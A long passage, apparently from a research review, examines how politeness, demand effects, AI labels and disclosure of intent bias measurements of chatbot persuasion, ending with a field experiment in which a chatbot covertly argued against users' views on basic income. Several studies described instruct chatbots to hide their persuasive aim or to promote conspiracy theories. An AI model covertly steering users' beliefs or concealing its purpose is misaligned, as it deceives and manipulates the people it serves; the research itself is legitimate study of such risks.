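Mummolo and Peterson looked for signs of this problem by comparing participants who had correctly guessed one experiment's hypothesis, without being told it, with those who had not. The next experiment's effect was six percentage points larger among those who had guessed correctly, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If it was entirely a demand effect, it would have raised the average effect by two to three points, from about 18 to 21. An increase of that size would matter little in most political experiments,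 but it is a quarter to a third of the 9.4-point average effect in the 2025 chatbot experiments.

### Pleasing the researcher and being polite to the chatbot

Demand effects and politeness can look the same in the data, but they require different precautions. A cover story about the study's purpose might stop participants from trying to please the researchers, but it would not stop them from being polite to the chatbot.

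The two biases can also push in opposite directions. If the researchers say they hope people will resist the chatbot, a participant who wants to please them will move the slider less, while one who is polite to the chatbot will still move it towards the chatbot's position. None of the demand experiments described above used a chatbot that argued with participants, so they can't show whether people agree with a chatbot out of politeness.

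### An AI label that told people what they already knew

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, by Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr, reports the most informative test of what people know about a chatbot. The experiment involved 1,500 UK adults in July 2026, a week before an AI Act rule began requiring providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI.

Participants rated one of 60 policies, talked with a chatbot for two to six turns, and then rated the policy again. Everyone learned that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.6-terra and used the fact-based instructions that had been most persuasive in the 2025 experiments.

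The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three disclosure conditions. The first group saw an ordinary chat window. The second had to spend at least ten seconds on a page with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their partner was a chatbot, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. The third group saw the same page with a warning that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion. The warning quoted those instructions, named the position the chatbot would argue for, and stated that it would not admit to persuading them. The chatbot's server received no information about which condition a person was in, so the chatbot could not adapt to it.

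| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, persuasive purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made almost no difference. Adjusted for people's starting attitudes, the shift was 0.06 points larger with the label. A non-significant difference alone would not show that the label was unimportant, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter.

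Before collecting the data, they chose 3.7 points in either direction as the limit, which is about 0.15 standard deviations. They then tested whether the label could have lowered the shift by at least that much, and whether it could have raised it by at least that much. The data ruled out both. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval around the difference lies inside the limits:

−3.7 < −1.97 and 2.08 < 3.7

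The label may have had some effect, but it was probably small. Although the limit of 3.7 points was fairly generous, at nearly 30% of the shift without a disclosure, the interval would also have fitted inside a limit of 2.1 points, or about 17% of that shift.

The label could hardly have changed people's responses, because almost all of them already knew the chatbot was an AI. When asked whom they had talked with, 98% of participants without a label said an AI chatbot, compared with 99% in the other two groups. Nearly 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. The experiment therefore shows what happens when researchers remind people that a chatbot is an AI, but not how the same people would have responded if they had thought it was human.

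### Labels that change what people believe about the source

People are much less sure who wrote a short text. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans were given an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes. Some messages were labeled as written by an expert AI model, some as written by a human policy expert, and some had no label. Of the people who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it.

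The messages moved people by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Because this AI label did change what many people believed, the result is better evidence that source matters little to persuasion than the chatbot experiment is. The result is still limited to uncontroversial policies and to attitudes towards AI in 2024. Gallegos and colleagues described both the AI and the human author as experts, and people might be less impressed by an AI without that description. Older participants were less persuaded by messages labelled as AI-written than by those labelled as human-written.

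Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether a chatbot's label affects how much it persuades people in conversation. Their 955 participants held a conspiracy belief or another belief that experts reject, and GPT-4o argued against that belief for two rounds. The researchers introduced GPT-4o to some people as an AI and to others as an "expert", and instructed it to write in either a neutral or a more human style. Confidence fell by about ten points for conspiracy beliefs and five for the others, and neither the label nor the style made a significant difference.

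The "expert" label did not convince everyone. In their comments afterwards, 45% of the people who saw it described their partner clearly as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. More people also dropped out of the expert group, 47.5% compared with 42.7%. The result held when Boissin and colleagues excluded those who suspected an AI, and when they assumed that everyone who dropped out kept their original belief.

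A later experiment with a similar design had a different result. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people debated a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points among people who knew it was an AI and by 12.9 among those who believed they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. Ballot and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought people would find it easier to back down in front of a machine. People also saw the supposed human as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom.

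The researchers suggest that people may trust AI less on health questions, or that trust in it had fallen since the earlier experiment. But the gap could also come from the way they selected participants. They excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and had no reason to exclude similar people from the AI group. People who see through a false story may also be harder to persuade. In the extreme case where none of the 87 had changed their minds, including them would reduce the average fall in the human-label group to

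(182 × 12.9) / (182 + 87) ≈ 8.7 points

The human label's advantage would then shrink from almost six points to less than two. The excluded people had started just as confident in their theories as those who stayed, but this doesn't show they were equally easy to persuade.

In the table, a negative number means the AI label made the arguments less persuasive. Boissin and colleagues are not included because they report only that the difference between labels was not significant.

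| Source | Comparison | Difference in points | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | AI label or none | 0.1 | −2.0 to 2.1 (90%) |
| Gallegos and colleagues | AI label or none | 0.1 | −1.7 to 2.0 (95%) |
| Gallegos and colleagues | AI or human label | −1.0 | −2.9 to 0.8 (95%) |
| Ballot and colleagues | AI or human label | −5.9 | −9.2 to −2.6 (95%) |

Labels seem to affect what people say about a message more than whether it persuades them. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people rated an adviser as less competent after learning it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. In another, people judged identical arguments to be less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written. A study that asks people how convincing an argument was could therefore find an effect of the label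 that would not appear in a study of their attitudes.

Labels matter more when the source is part of the evidence. An argument about rail fares can be just as good whoever wrote it, but a photograph of a flood is evidence of the flood only if someone took it there. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling AI-generated images reduced belief in what they implied by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another.

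### What changed when people knew the purpose

Revealing the chatbot's purpose and instructions had a much clearer effect than the AI label. It reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone, with a 95% interval from 4.4 to 9.3. The estimated effect went in the same direction for all 60 policies. Only 79% of the people who had seen the full disclosure remembered it afterwards. If it affected only those who remembered it, it reduced their shift by about 8.6 points. But some of the others may have read the disclosure, acted on it and then forgotten where they had seen it.

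People who knew the purpose stayed for slightly more turns than people without a disclosure, so they were not simply trying to finish sooner. Of those who knew, 15.5% openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, using phrases such as "not convinced", compared with about 7% of people in the other two groups. Those who knew the purpose also said they had looked harder for flaws in its arguments. They felt five points colder towards it on a 100-point scale, but were hardly any angrier.

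Even without a disclosure, participants somewhat agreed on average that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, at about 4.6 on a seven-point scale. The full disclosure raised this to about 5.2. Perceived manipulation also rose, from about 2.6 to 3.2, still below the middle of the scale. Many participants apparently did not regard a chatbot that argued with facts as manipulative, even after reading that it had been instructed to hide its aim.

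A warning about political bias has a similar but weaker effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that the model's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning also mentioned donations by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and included a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

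Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. Participants who saw this warning also wrote more and argued more. A general warning that AI systems can be biased did not reduce persuasion as much, which suggests that participants cared whether the chatbot opposed them and were not just responding to any hint to be careful.

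People's expectations of a chatbot can also change how it behaves towards them. *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023) describes an experiment in which 310 people tried a chatbot for mental health support. The researchers told randomly assigned groups that it was caring, was manipulative or had no motives. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of the first group believed the description, compared with 44% of the second and 79% of the third. People who expected a caring chatbot rated its advice more highly, although all the groups used the same chatbot.

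They also wrote to it more warmly, and it answered more warmly in turn. The opposite happened with people who expected manipulation, and the difference grew as the conversation went on. Half the participants used a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early language model, and half used ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows fixed rules. Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot* reports that expectations made a difference only with GPT-3, while MIT News reports that they made a larger difference with GPT-3 than with ELIZA. A language model's replies depend on what a person writes, so people who start out suspicious may end up with a less friendly chatbot.

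This makes the effect of disclosing the chatbot's purpose harder to interpret. All participants used the same chatbot with the same instructions, and its messages were about equally long in every group. But participants who argued back will have received replies to their objections instead of more general arguments for the policy. The disclosure may therefore have changed what the chatbot said to participants as well as how they judged it.

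### Whether 12.6 or 6.3 points is the true effect

Participants who got the full disclosure were told exactly which answer the chatbot was meant to promote. If they had simply wanted to give that answer, the shift should have increased, but it halved. This is good evidence against the simplest kind of demand effect, in which people see what a persuasive chatbot is for and play along.

However, the disclosure revealed only what the campaign wanted, so participants could still guess at what the researchers expected. Those who read a prominent warning might think the researchers wanted to see whether it works. Participants trying to be "good subjects" would then resist the chatbot, or claim to have resisted it. The demand experiments suggest that few people would do this, but none of them tested a warning about a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could have checked for this effect by also telling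 a random half of each group that the researchers expected the warning to make no difference.

Pride could have the same effect. Participants who are warned that a machine will try to change their opinion may be more embarrassed to admit that it succeeded. They could hide a real change of mind by roughly repeating their first rating of the policy.

The measured shifts alone are not enough to tell these possibilities apart. The table shows three hypothetical ways to split the shifts between real change and reporting bias, all of which fit the results exactly.

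| Invented division of the measured shifts | No disclosure | Purpose and instructions shown |
|---|---|---|
| The warning helped people resist | 12.6 real, no bias | 6.3 real, no bias |
| The warning ended polite agreement | 6.3 real, 6.3 bias | 6.3 real, no bias |
| People hid their change of mind after the warning | 12.6 real, no bias | 12.6 real, −6.3 bias |

The evidence favours the first row as at least a large part of the explanation. People who knew the purpose argued with the chatbot more often during the conversation, and DiGiuseppe and Robison saw the same behaviour after their warnings. The second row requires politeness to account for half of the shift seen without disclosure, which is more than the earlier comparison with written messages suggested, although that comparison assumed that people are not polite to a text. A warning that made people only slightly colder towards the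 chatbot also seems unlikely to remove all of their politeness.

The explanation in the third row is the hardest to rule out. Someone who wants to seem independent may argue during the conversation, privately accept the chatbot's facts and then report no change. Asking participants immediately afterwards whether they resisted doesn't help, because they can give an answer that justifies what they just reported. It's also possible that some participants resisted the arguments while others hid that they had accepted them.

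The effects measured with and without the disclosure, if both are accurate, are useful for different purposes. A regulator worried about campaigns that hide their aims needs the effect without a disclosure, while one considering mandatory warnings needs to know how much influence would remain after a warning. It would therefore be wrong to treat the 6.3 points that remained with the disclosure as the true effect and the 6.3 points it removed as error.

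Neither figure should be taken as a measure of how persuasive chatbots are in general, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately chose policies on which people had been easy to persuade in the 2025 experiments. They also had no control chat on an unrelated topic, so both shifts include any change caused by answering twice. Comparing the groups cancels out that change, which makes the 6.8-point reduction a more reliable measure of how the disclosure changed people's answers than either shift is alone. However, some of the reduction may be a change only in what people were willing to admit.

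## Later questionnaires and real actions as checks

Researchers have two simple ways to check whether people meant what they said after talking to a chatbot. They can ask again days or weeks later, when the chatbot is gone and people no longer need to be polite to it. They can also give people a chance to act on their new opinion by signing a petition or giving away money, which demands more of them than moving a slider on a rating scale.

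A later questionnaire is a useful check only if people don't feel bound by their first answers. Offering people a real action helps only if it demands more than they would do out of courtesy. Requiring them to spend money may not be enough, since people sometimes buy raffle tickets from colleagues just to be polite.

A delayed questionnaire is also better at ruling out politeness than at detecting it. If a shift lasts for months, politeness that ended with the conversation can't explain it. If a shift of ten points falls to four, six points may have been politeness, or all ten may have been real and people forgot most of the arguments. In the 2025 political experiments, GPT-4o's effect shrank by more than half within a month, and either explanation fits.

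### Conspiracy beliefs two months later

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that chatbots can change minds for longer. American participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis covered people who started at 50 or above.

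Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, knowing it was an AI. This took 8.4 minutes on average. For 60% of them, the model argued against the theory and answered the evidence they had just given. The rest talked with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone then rated the same sentence again.

In the first experiment, with 774 people, the persuasive conversation lowered confidence by 16.8 points more than the control conversation did. About 27% of the persuasion group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect in a second experiment was 12.3 points. The control chatbot gave people no position to agree with, so polite agreement could explain part of these differences.

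Costello and colleagues put the same questions to participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months. Average confidence had not changed detectably since the end of the conversation, and the 95% interval for the change over two months ran from −2.2 to 2.3 points. This limits how much of the effect could have been short-lived courtesy. The interval seems to come from a model that averages the treatment and control groups, in which case a rebound among the 60% in the treatment group would appear at only 60% of its true size. Even then, the largest rebound that fits the data is about

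2.3 / 0.6 ≈ 3.8 points

or less than a quarter of the original effect. This assumes that the control group stayed the same and that nothing else lowered belief while the courtesy wore off. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but the effect was still 12.7 points when the researchers assumed that all of them had returned to their original belief.

The first experiment also tracked belief in 15 widespread conspiracy theories. Confidence in the theories people had believed beforehand fell by 9.4 points after the persuasive conversation and 3.3 after the control one, and a difference of 5.3 points remained two months later. Someone being polite to a chatbot about the moon landing has no reason to change their answer about the death of Princess Diana, unless they also want to look sensible to the researchers, because the conversation suggests what the researchers think of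 such theories.

In the second experiment, people who had talked about their theory were also more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted it. They were not significantly less willing to join a protest supporting it, although few had wanted to beforehand. These were stated intentions, which are as easy to report as beliefs, so they don't show whether people acted differently.

The published data contained errors. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a mistake in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 2,044 believers, down from 2,190, and still reported a fall of about 20% that lasted two months. The exact figures above may therefore change slightly, but the main result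 looks secure. Political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

### Later trials and the original transcripts

Boissin and colleagues found that the effect also held when people thought the chatbot was a human expert. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested other explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 people in total.

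| Version of the conversation | Average fall in confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | |
| Usual conversation | 10.9 |
| People told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI instructed to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| AI instructed to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
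| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | |
| Usual conversation | 14.6 |
| One written message | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

The version of the chatbot that used no facts gives the best estimate of how much courtesy might matter. It still told people their theory was false, and it used more stories and appeals to empathy than the usual version. If people had lowered their ratings mainly to be agreeable, they should have done so for this version too, but their confidence fell by only 3.8 points. This estimate assumes that people felt equally obliged to both versions. They may have felt more obliged to the usual one, because it is harder to dismiss a partner who has just answered your evidence point by point.

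The first experiment was less informative about the other versions, because each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the usual effect. Telling people about the AI's aim reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, but the interval extends to a reduction of 6.1. The experiment therefore doesn't quite rule out a halving like the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found when they disclosed their chatbot's purpose and instructions.

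Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election, using a comparison that removes part of the demand effect. Conversations with an AI about those claims reduced confidence in them more than an unrelated conversation did, and more than a simple statement that the claim was incorrect. The statement also told people which answer the researchers considered right, so knowing that answer can't explain the whole reduction.

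Other trials have tested the approach on different conspiracy theories. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tried it with 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. The conversations durably reduced belief, according to *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, published by the ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism and supported the study. Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that chatbots can also counter theories that are still emerging.

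Researchers can rarely run the same delayed check on harmful persuasion. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), people named a theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued either for it or against it. Belief rose when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell when it argued against it. Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then talked with a second chatbot that corrected the first, and their belief fell. They may have followed the better evidence, or they may have agreed with whichever chatbot had spoken last. Waiting two months before the correction would help to tell these explanations apart, but would leave people with false beliefs in the meantime.

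Brown, Wardle and Scales (2026) studied the transcripts of the 2024 conversations to see how people had resisted the chatbot. According to Wardle and colleagues' summary of the analysis, resistance was especially important among the people most invested in their theory. Some of those who weren't convinced simply said so, but others were furious, including one who was "sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses".

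Not all participants were polite to the chatbot, which complicates the follow-up result. An angry participant might refuse to lower their rating in front of the chatbot and then concede a point weeks later, while a polite one returns to their original belief. If there were enough of both, the average would stay the same even though neither group's first answer was accurate. Researchers could check for this by comparing how polite and hostile participants' ratings changed between the conversation and the follow-up.

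The transcripts also show the chatbot frequently using techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that relies on open questions, affirmation and reflecting back what a person has said, although its short prompt never mentioned the method. These techniques could well make people like the chatbot or feel obliged to it. However, in the later experiments Costello and colleagues linked larger falls in belief to factual argument, not to rapport. Participants' chat messages can't rule out social influence either, because someone may type "good point" out of politeness.

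### Moral judgements after two weeks

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, whose 53 participants liked the persuasive and control chatbots about equally, also included a delayed check. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral the behavior was in various scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and four with a control chatbot that avoided moral questions. They rated the scenarios again straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so again about two weeks later.

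When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. It argued for strictness with only 26 of the people in the analysis, and their average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the control scenarios hardly changed. Neither average moved back toward its starting value during the two weeks, which counts against short-lived politeness as the explanation.

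Regression to the mean is another possible explanation for the result. When people answer a question again, unusually high or low answers tend to move towards the middle of the scale even without persuasion. The chatbot also always pushed towards the middle, arguing for leniency when someone's first rating was above it and for strictness when it was below. The control scenarios started at an average of 5.4, so movements from above and below would have cancelled out and left their average unchanged. Regression could also make the effect appear to grow, because people are less likely to remember and repeat their first rating after two weeks. The researchers report that additional analyses ruled out regression to the mean, but a larger study should compare persuasive and control scenarios that started with the same rating.

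Participants also rated how severely each wrongdoer should be punished. The persuasive chatbot moved these ratings slightly at first, but the overall effect had disappeared two weeks later. The researchers point out that they had instructed the chatbot to change judgements of immorality, not punishment. Another possible explanation is that people's moral views changed less than their ratings of immorality did.

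### Disguised follow-ups and the wish to stay consistent

Both studies repeated questions that participants had already answered for the same researchers. A participant who recognised the questions could remember the chatbot, guess what the researchers hoped to find, or try to match an earlier answer.

Researchers can disguise the follow-up as an unrelated study. They invite everyone from both groups to a survey with a different title and design, and place the question they care about among dozens on other subjects. They then use an identification number to link each person's answers across the two studies, and explain the connection at the end. Participants have to consent to this use of their data, so the consent form has to be honest without revealing the purpose.

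The wording of a later question can also reveal its link to the earlier experiment. In the conspiracy experiments, people rated a sentence based on their own description, which they would probably recognise two months later. A standard list of theories would disguise the link better. Among the 303 people in the first experiment who had named a theory very similar to one on the standard list, confidence in the standard version fell by 12 points relative to the control group, so the effect does not depend on personal wording.

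Disguising the later survey doesn't fully remove the wish to stay consistent. The woman from the earlier example still thinks a high-speed rail line deserves 40 out of 100 but politely says 48. Two months later she has forgotten the number, but she remembers saying that the chatbot had made some fair points. If she recognises the survey, she may answer 47 to avoid looking fickle. If she doesn't, she has nobody to impress, but she may still want to see herself as someone who meant what she said.

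By then she may also have persuaded herself. If she has told a friend that the rail line might not be such a bad idea, and now believes it, her polite answer has led to a real change of mind. The follow-up should count that change, even though the social mechanism behind it began as reporting bias.

Researchers can test how much the first answer matters by leaving it out for a random half of the participants:

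effect of answering early = (treatment − control, asked twice) − (treatment − control, asked only later)

Suppose the chatbot's effect after two months is 12 points among people who also answered right after the conversation and 8 points among those who did not. Answering early would then account for 4 of the 12 points, though we couldn't tell whether those 4 points came from wanting to look consistent or from self-persuasion. The 8-point effect in the second group could not have come from sticking to an answer given right after the conversation, because that group never gave one.

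### Real petitions and donations

For the second check, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part more than once (*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, 2026). Chatbots tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. The control group talked about a neutral topic, such as recycling or antibiotics.

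The researchers then asked everyone whether they wanted to sign. They counted people as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a petition page, agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind it, and clicked to sign. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, people could donate part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, and those who had talked with a persuasive chatbot gave the organisation 8p more on average. They also clicked slightly more often in a tedious task that raised money for it, but this difference was not statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. When they could switch the money raised to another charity at no cost to themselves, they were 11.3 percentage points more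 likely to leave it with the organisation. In the second experiment, the persuasive conversation made people 6.1 percentage points more likely to direct a separate 25p to the organisation.

However, someone who sincerely supports a cause will also sign a petition more readily than they will give money, so a smaller response to a more demanding request is not evidence of courtesy.

### Why attitudes and signatures moved differently

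Hackenburg and colleagues also measured support for each petition before and after the conversation. They found no clear sign that the chatbots that increased support most also produced the most signatures, which we would expect if attitude experiments were a good guide to behaviour. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

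Those correlations are very uncertain, because they treat each condition as a single data point however many people took part in it. A standard way to calculate the interval is to convert the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

then add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of conditions, and convert the results back. This gives −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. With eight conditions, even a correlation of 0.7 would narrowly miss statistical significance. The results fit no relationship at all, but also a fairly strong one.

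Errors in the estimated effects weaken the correlation further. In the second experiment, the test for differences in signing between the eight strategies gave a statistic of 22.4, when chance alone would produce about 7. Roughly 7/22.4, or 31%, of the variation between strategies was therefore noise. Even if the researchers had measured the effects on attitudes perfectly, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear on average as about

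0.6 × √(1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.5

The strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which makes any relationship hard to see.

The chatbots' instructions provide better evidence. The table compares instructions to supply facts about the issue with the other persuasive instructions.

| Effect compared with the control group | Facts about the issue | Other instructions |
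|---|---|---|
| Support for the petition, first experiment | 0.20 SD | 0.07 SD |
| Signing, first experiment | 12 points | 13 points |
| Signing, second experiment | 16 points | 20 points |

Facts changed attitudes more but were no better at getting people to sign. A developer who relied on an attitude survey to choose a chatbot could misjudge which one would get more signatures.

The researchers also found that chatbots from which people said they had learned more had larger effects on support, with a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment. The correlation with signing was −0.15. They take this as further evidence that information changes attitudes but does not drive action. Reporting bias could contribute to the contrast, though, because people report both learning and support on a questionnaire. A chatbot that made people more polite would raise both ratings, so the two would correlate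 even if nobody had learned anything. The instructions were assigned at random, so politeness is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but gratitude for the facts could still contribute.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the chatbots both persuaded and mobilised people. Persuasion changes the minds of people who disagree or are undecided, while mobilisation gets people who already agree to act. In their data, the chatbots changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, and affected signing mainly among those who had. A woman who has always wanted to protect ancient trees may rate her support at seven out of seven before and after the chat, but sign because the chatbot asked her to. A man whose support rises from three to four may still not sign. The researchers checked that the pattern did not arise merely because supporters had no room to move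 up the scale.

Exploring who responded was not the main purpose of the experiments, but the findings fit the other results well. They also mean that signatures are a poor check on reported attitudes, since the woman could have signed without being persuaded and the man could have answered sincerely without signing. To check a reported change of mind, researchers would have to offer people who started as opponents an action that someone with their new opinion would normally take.

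The correlations also compare conditions rather than individuals. Within a condition, people whose support rose may have been much more likely to sign than the others, even if the conditions with the largest average rise did not produce the most signatures.

### Signing as a favour to the chatbot

When someone signs a petition minutes after a chatbot asks them to, the signature can itself be a social response. The person has spent several minutes with a chatbot that responded to their views and answered their questions, so refusing may feel rude. If they sign out of courtesy, then courtesy is a social mechanism, as reciprocity was in the colour-comparison experiment. The petition still gains a real signature, and it is correct to count that as the chatbot's influence on behaviour.

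Signing doesn't show that a person was convinced. One of the eight strategies in the second experiment, commitment escalation, was designed to use people's wish to be consistent. The chatbot led them from shared values to stated intentions and then to explicit pledges, so that signing seemed the only consistent thing to do. This strategy raised signing by 20.6 points, while presenting facts about the issue raised it by 16.2. The comparison doesn't prove that the wish for consistency produced the extra signatures, but it shows that a chatbot can get people to act without relying mainly on evidence.

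The persuasive chatbot argued for the petition and asked people to sign, while the control chatbot did neither, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of the argument from that of the request. A third group could have a friendly chat about recycling that ends with a polite request to sign but includes no argument. Suppose 20% of the control group sign, 30% of those who get only the request, and 40% of those who talk to the persuasive chatbot. Half of the 20-point effect would then come from being asked by a friendly chatbot, and half from what the full persuasive conversation added.

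Researchers could also combine the two checks. A week later, they could email everyone who signed and ask them to confirm or withdraw their signature. Some sincere supporters would ignore the email, so researchers would need to compare the persuaded signers with people in the control group who signed without any persuasion. If the persuaded signers withdrew more often, some of them had probably signed because of how they felt at the end of the conversation. They might have signed to be polite, or because of an argument that seemed weaker a week later.

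## Eight weeks of covert persuasion compared with one open conversation

Velez and colleagues tested how much a chatbot persuades people when they mostly choose what to talk about, and added a conventional survey experiment for comparison. Eight weeks with the covertly persuasive chatbot had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation in the survey experiment. The two groups differed in too many ways for this gap to show how much politeness inflates the effects measured in survey experiments.

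### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and invited them to try a new chatbot. It worked much like ChatGPT or Claude, with web search, voice conversations and a daily news digest. It ran on the language model DeepSeek V3.2 unless people switched to Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another AI could import a summary of their preferences from it.

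For four weeks, participants used the chatbot for ordinary tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks, and paid everyone $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

| Group | People | Chatbot during the eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Instructed to argue against their view | About autumn |
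| Open conversation | 632 | Unmodified | Argued against their view |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | About autumn |

The topic was universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The researchers chose it because many Americans have no firm opinion on it and it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money. In the covert group, the chatbot argued for UBI with people who opposed it and against UBI with people who supported it. It could mention UBI at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only where relevant. For example, if someone asked for help with a budget after losing their job, the chatbot might add that a basic income would make the loss of pay easier to survive.

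In the final survey, participants answered three questions about UBI on five-point scales, had a short chat, and answered the same questions again. The researchers measured the covert effect before this chat and the effect of the open conversation just after it.

| Shift towards the chatbot's side (95% interval) | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| All three questions, in standard deviations (SDs) | 0.034 (just below 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
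| Payments of $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

Velez and colleagues call the covert effect statistically significant because they had planned a one-sided test, which can detect only movement towards the chatbot's side. The effect narrowly misses significance on the usual two-sided test. They also asked one of the three questions every week and detected no effect in any of the seven weekly surveys. The true effect may therefore be close to zero or twice the estimate, but either way it is far smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

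Before the main experiment, the researchers had people recruited through Prolific discuss UBI openly with one of the same two models. A single conversation shifted attitudes by 0.56 SDs with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude, so weak language models do not explain the main experiment's result.

### How often people met the argument

The researchers had expected the chatbot to mention UBI to nearly everyone in the covert group, but after five weeks it had mentioned it to only a third. The researchers then added an economic news story to the digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention. The chatbot mentioned UBI in an average of 3.0 conversations per person when it favoured UBI and 1.8 when it opposed it.

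An argument can't persuade people who never see it, so the average for the whole group understates the effect on those who did. Dividing by the share who saw a mention corrects for this:

effect among people who saw a mention = 0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SDs

The calculation assumes that the hidden instruction had no effect on the other 40%. That could be wrong if the instruction also influenced the chatbot's answers about taxes or welfare when it didn't name UBI. If those answers pushed people in the same direction, part of the 0.034 came from the 40%, and the effect on everyone else was smaller than 0.057.

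A mention is not always an argument, so Velez and colleagues also used a stricter measure. They counted people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. The instruction raised this share by 51 percentage points among those who answered the final survey, which gives an effect of 0.068 SDs, with an interval from 0 to 0.136. If these people had moved as far as the open-conversation group, the covert group's average shift would have been about

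0.36 × 0.51 ≈ 0.18 SDs

or more than five times what the researchers found. Lack of exposure therefore reduces the tenfold gap to a fivefold or sixfold one but does not close it. This comparison also assumes that people who brought up jobs and money were about as easy to persuade as everyone else.

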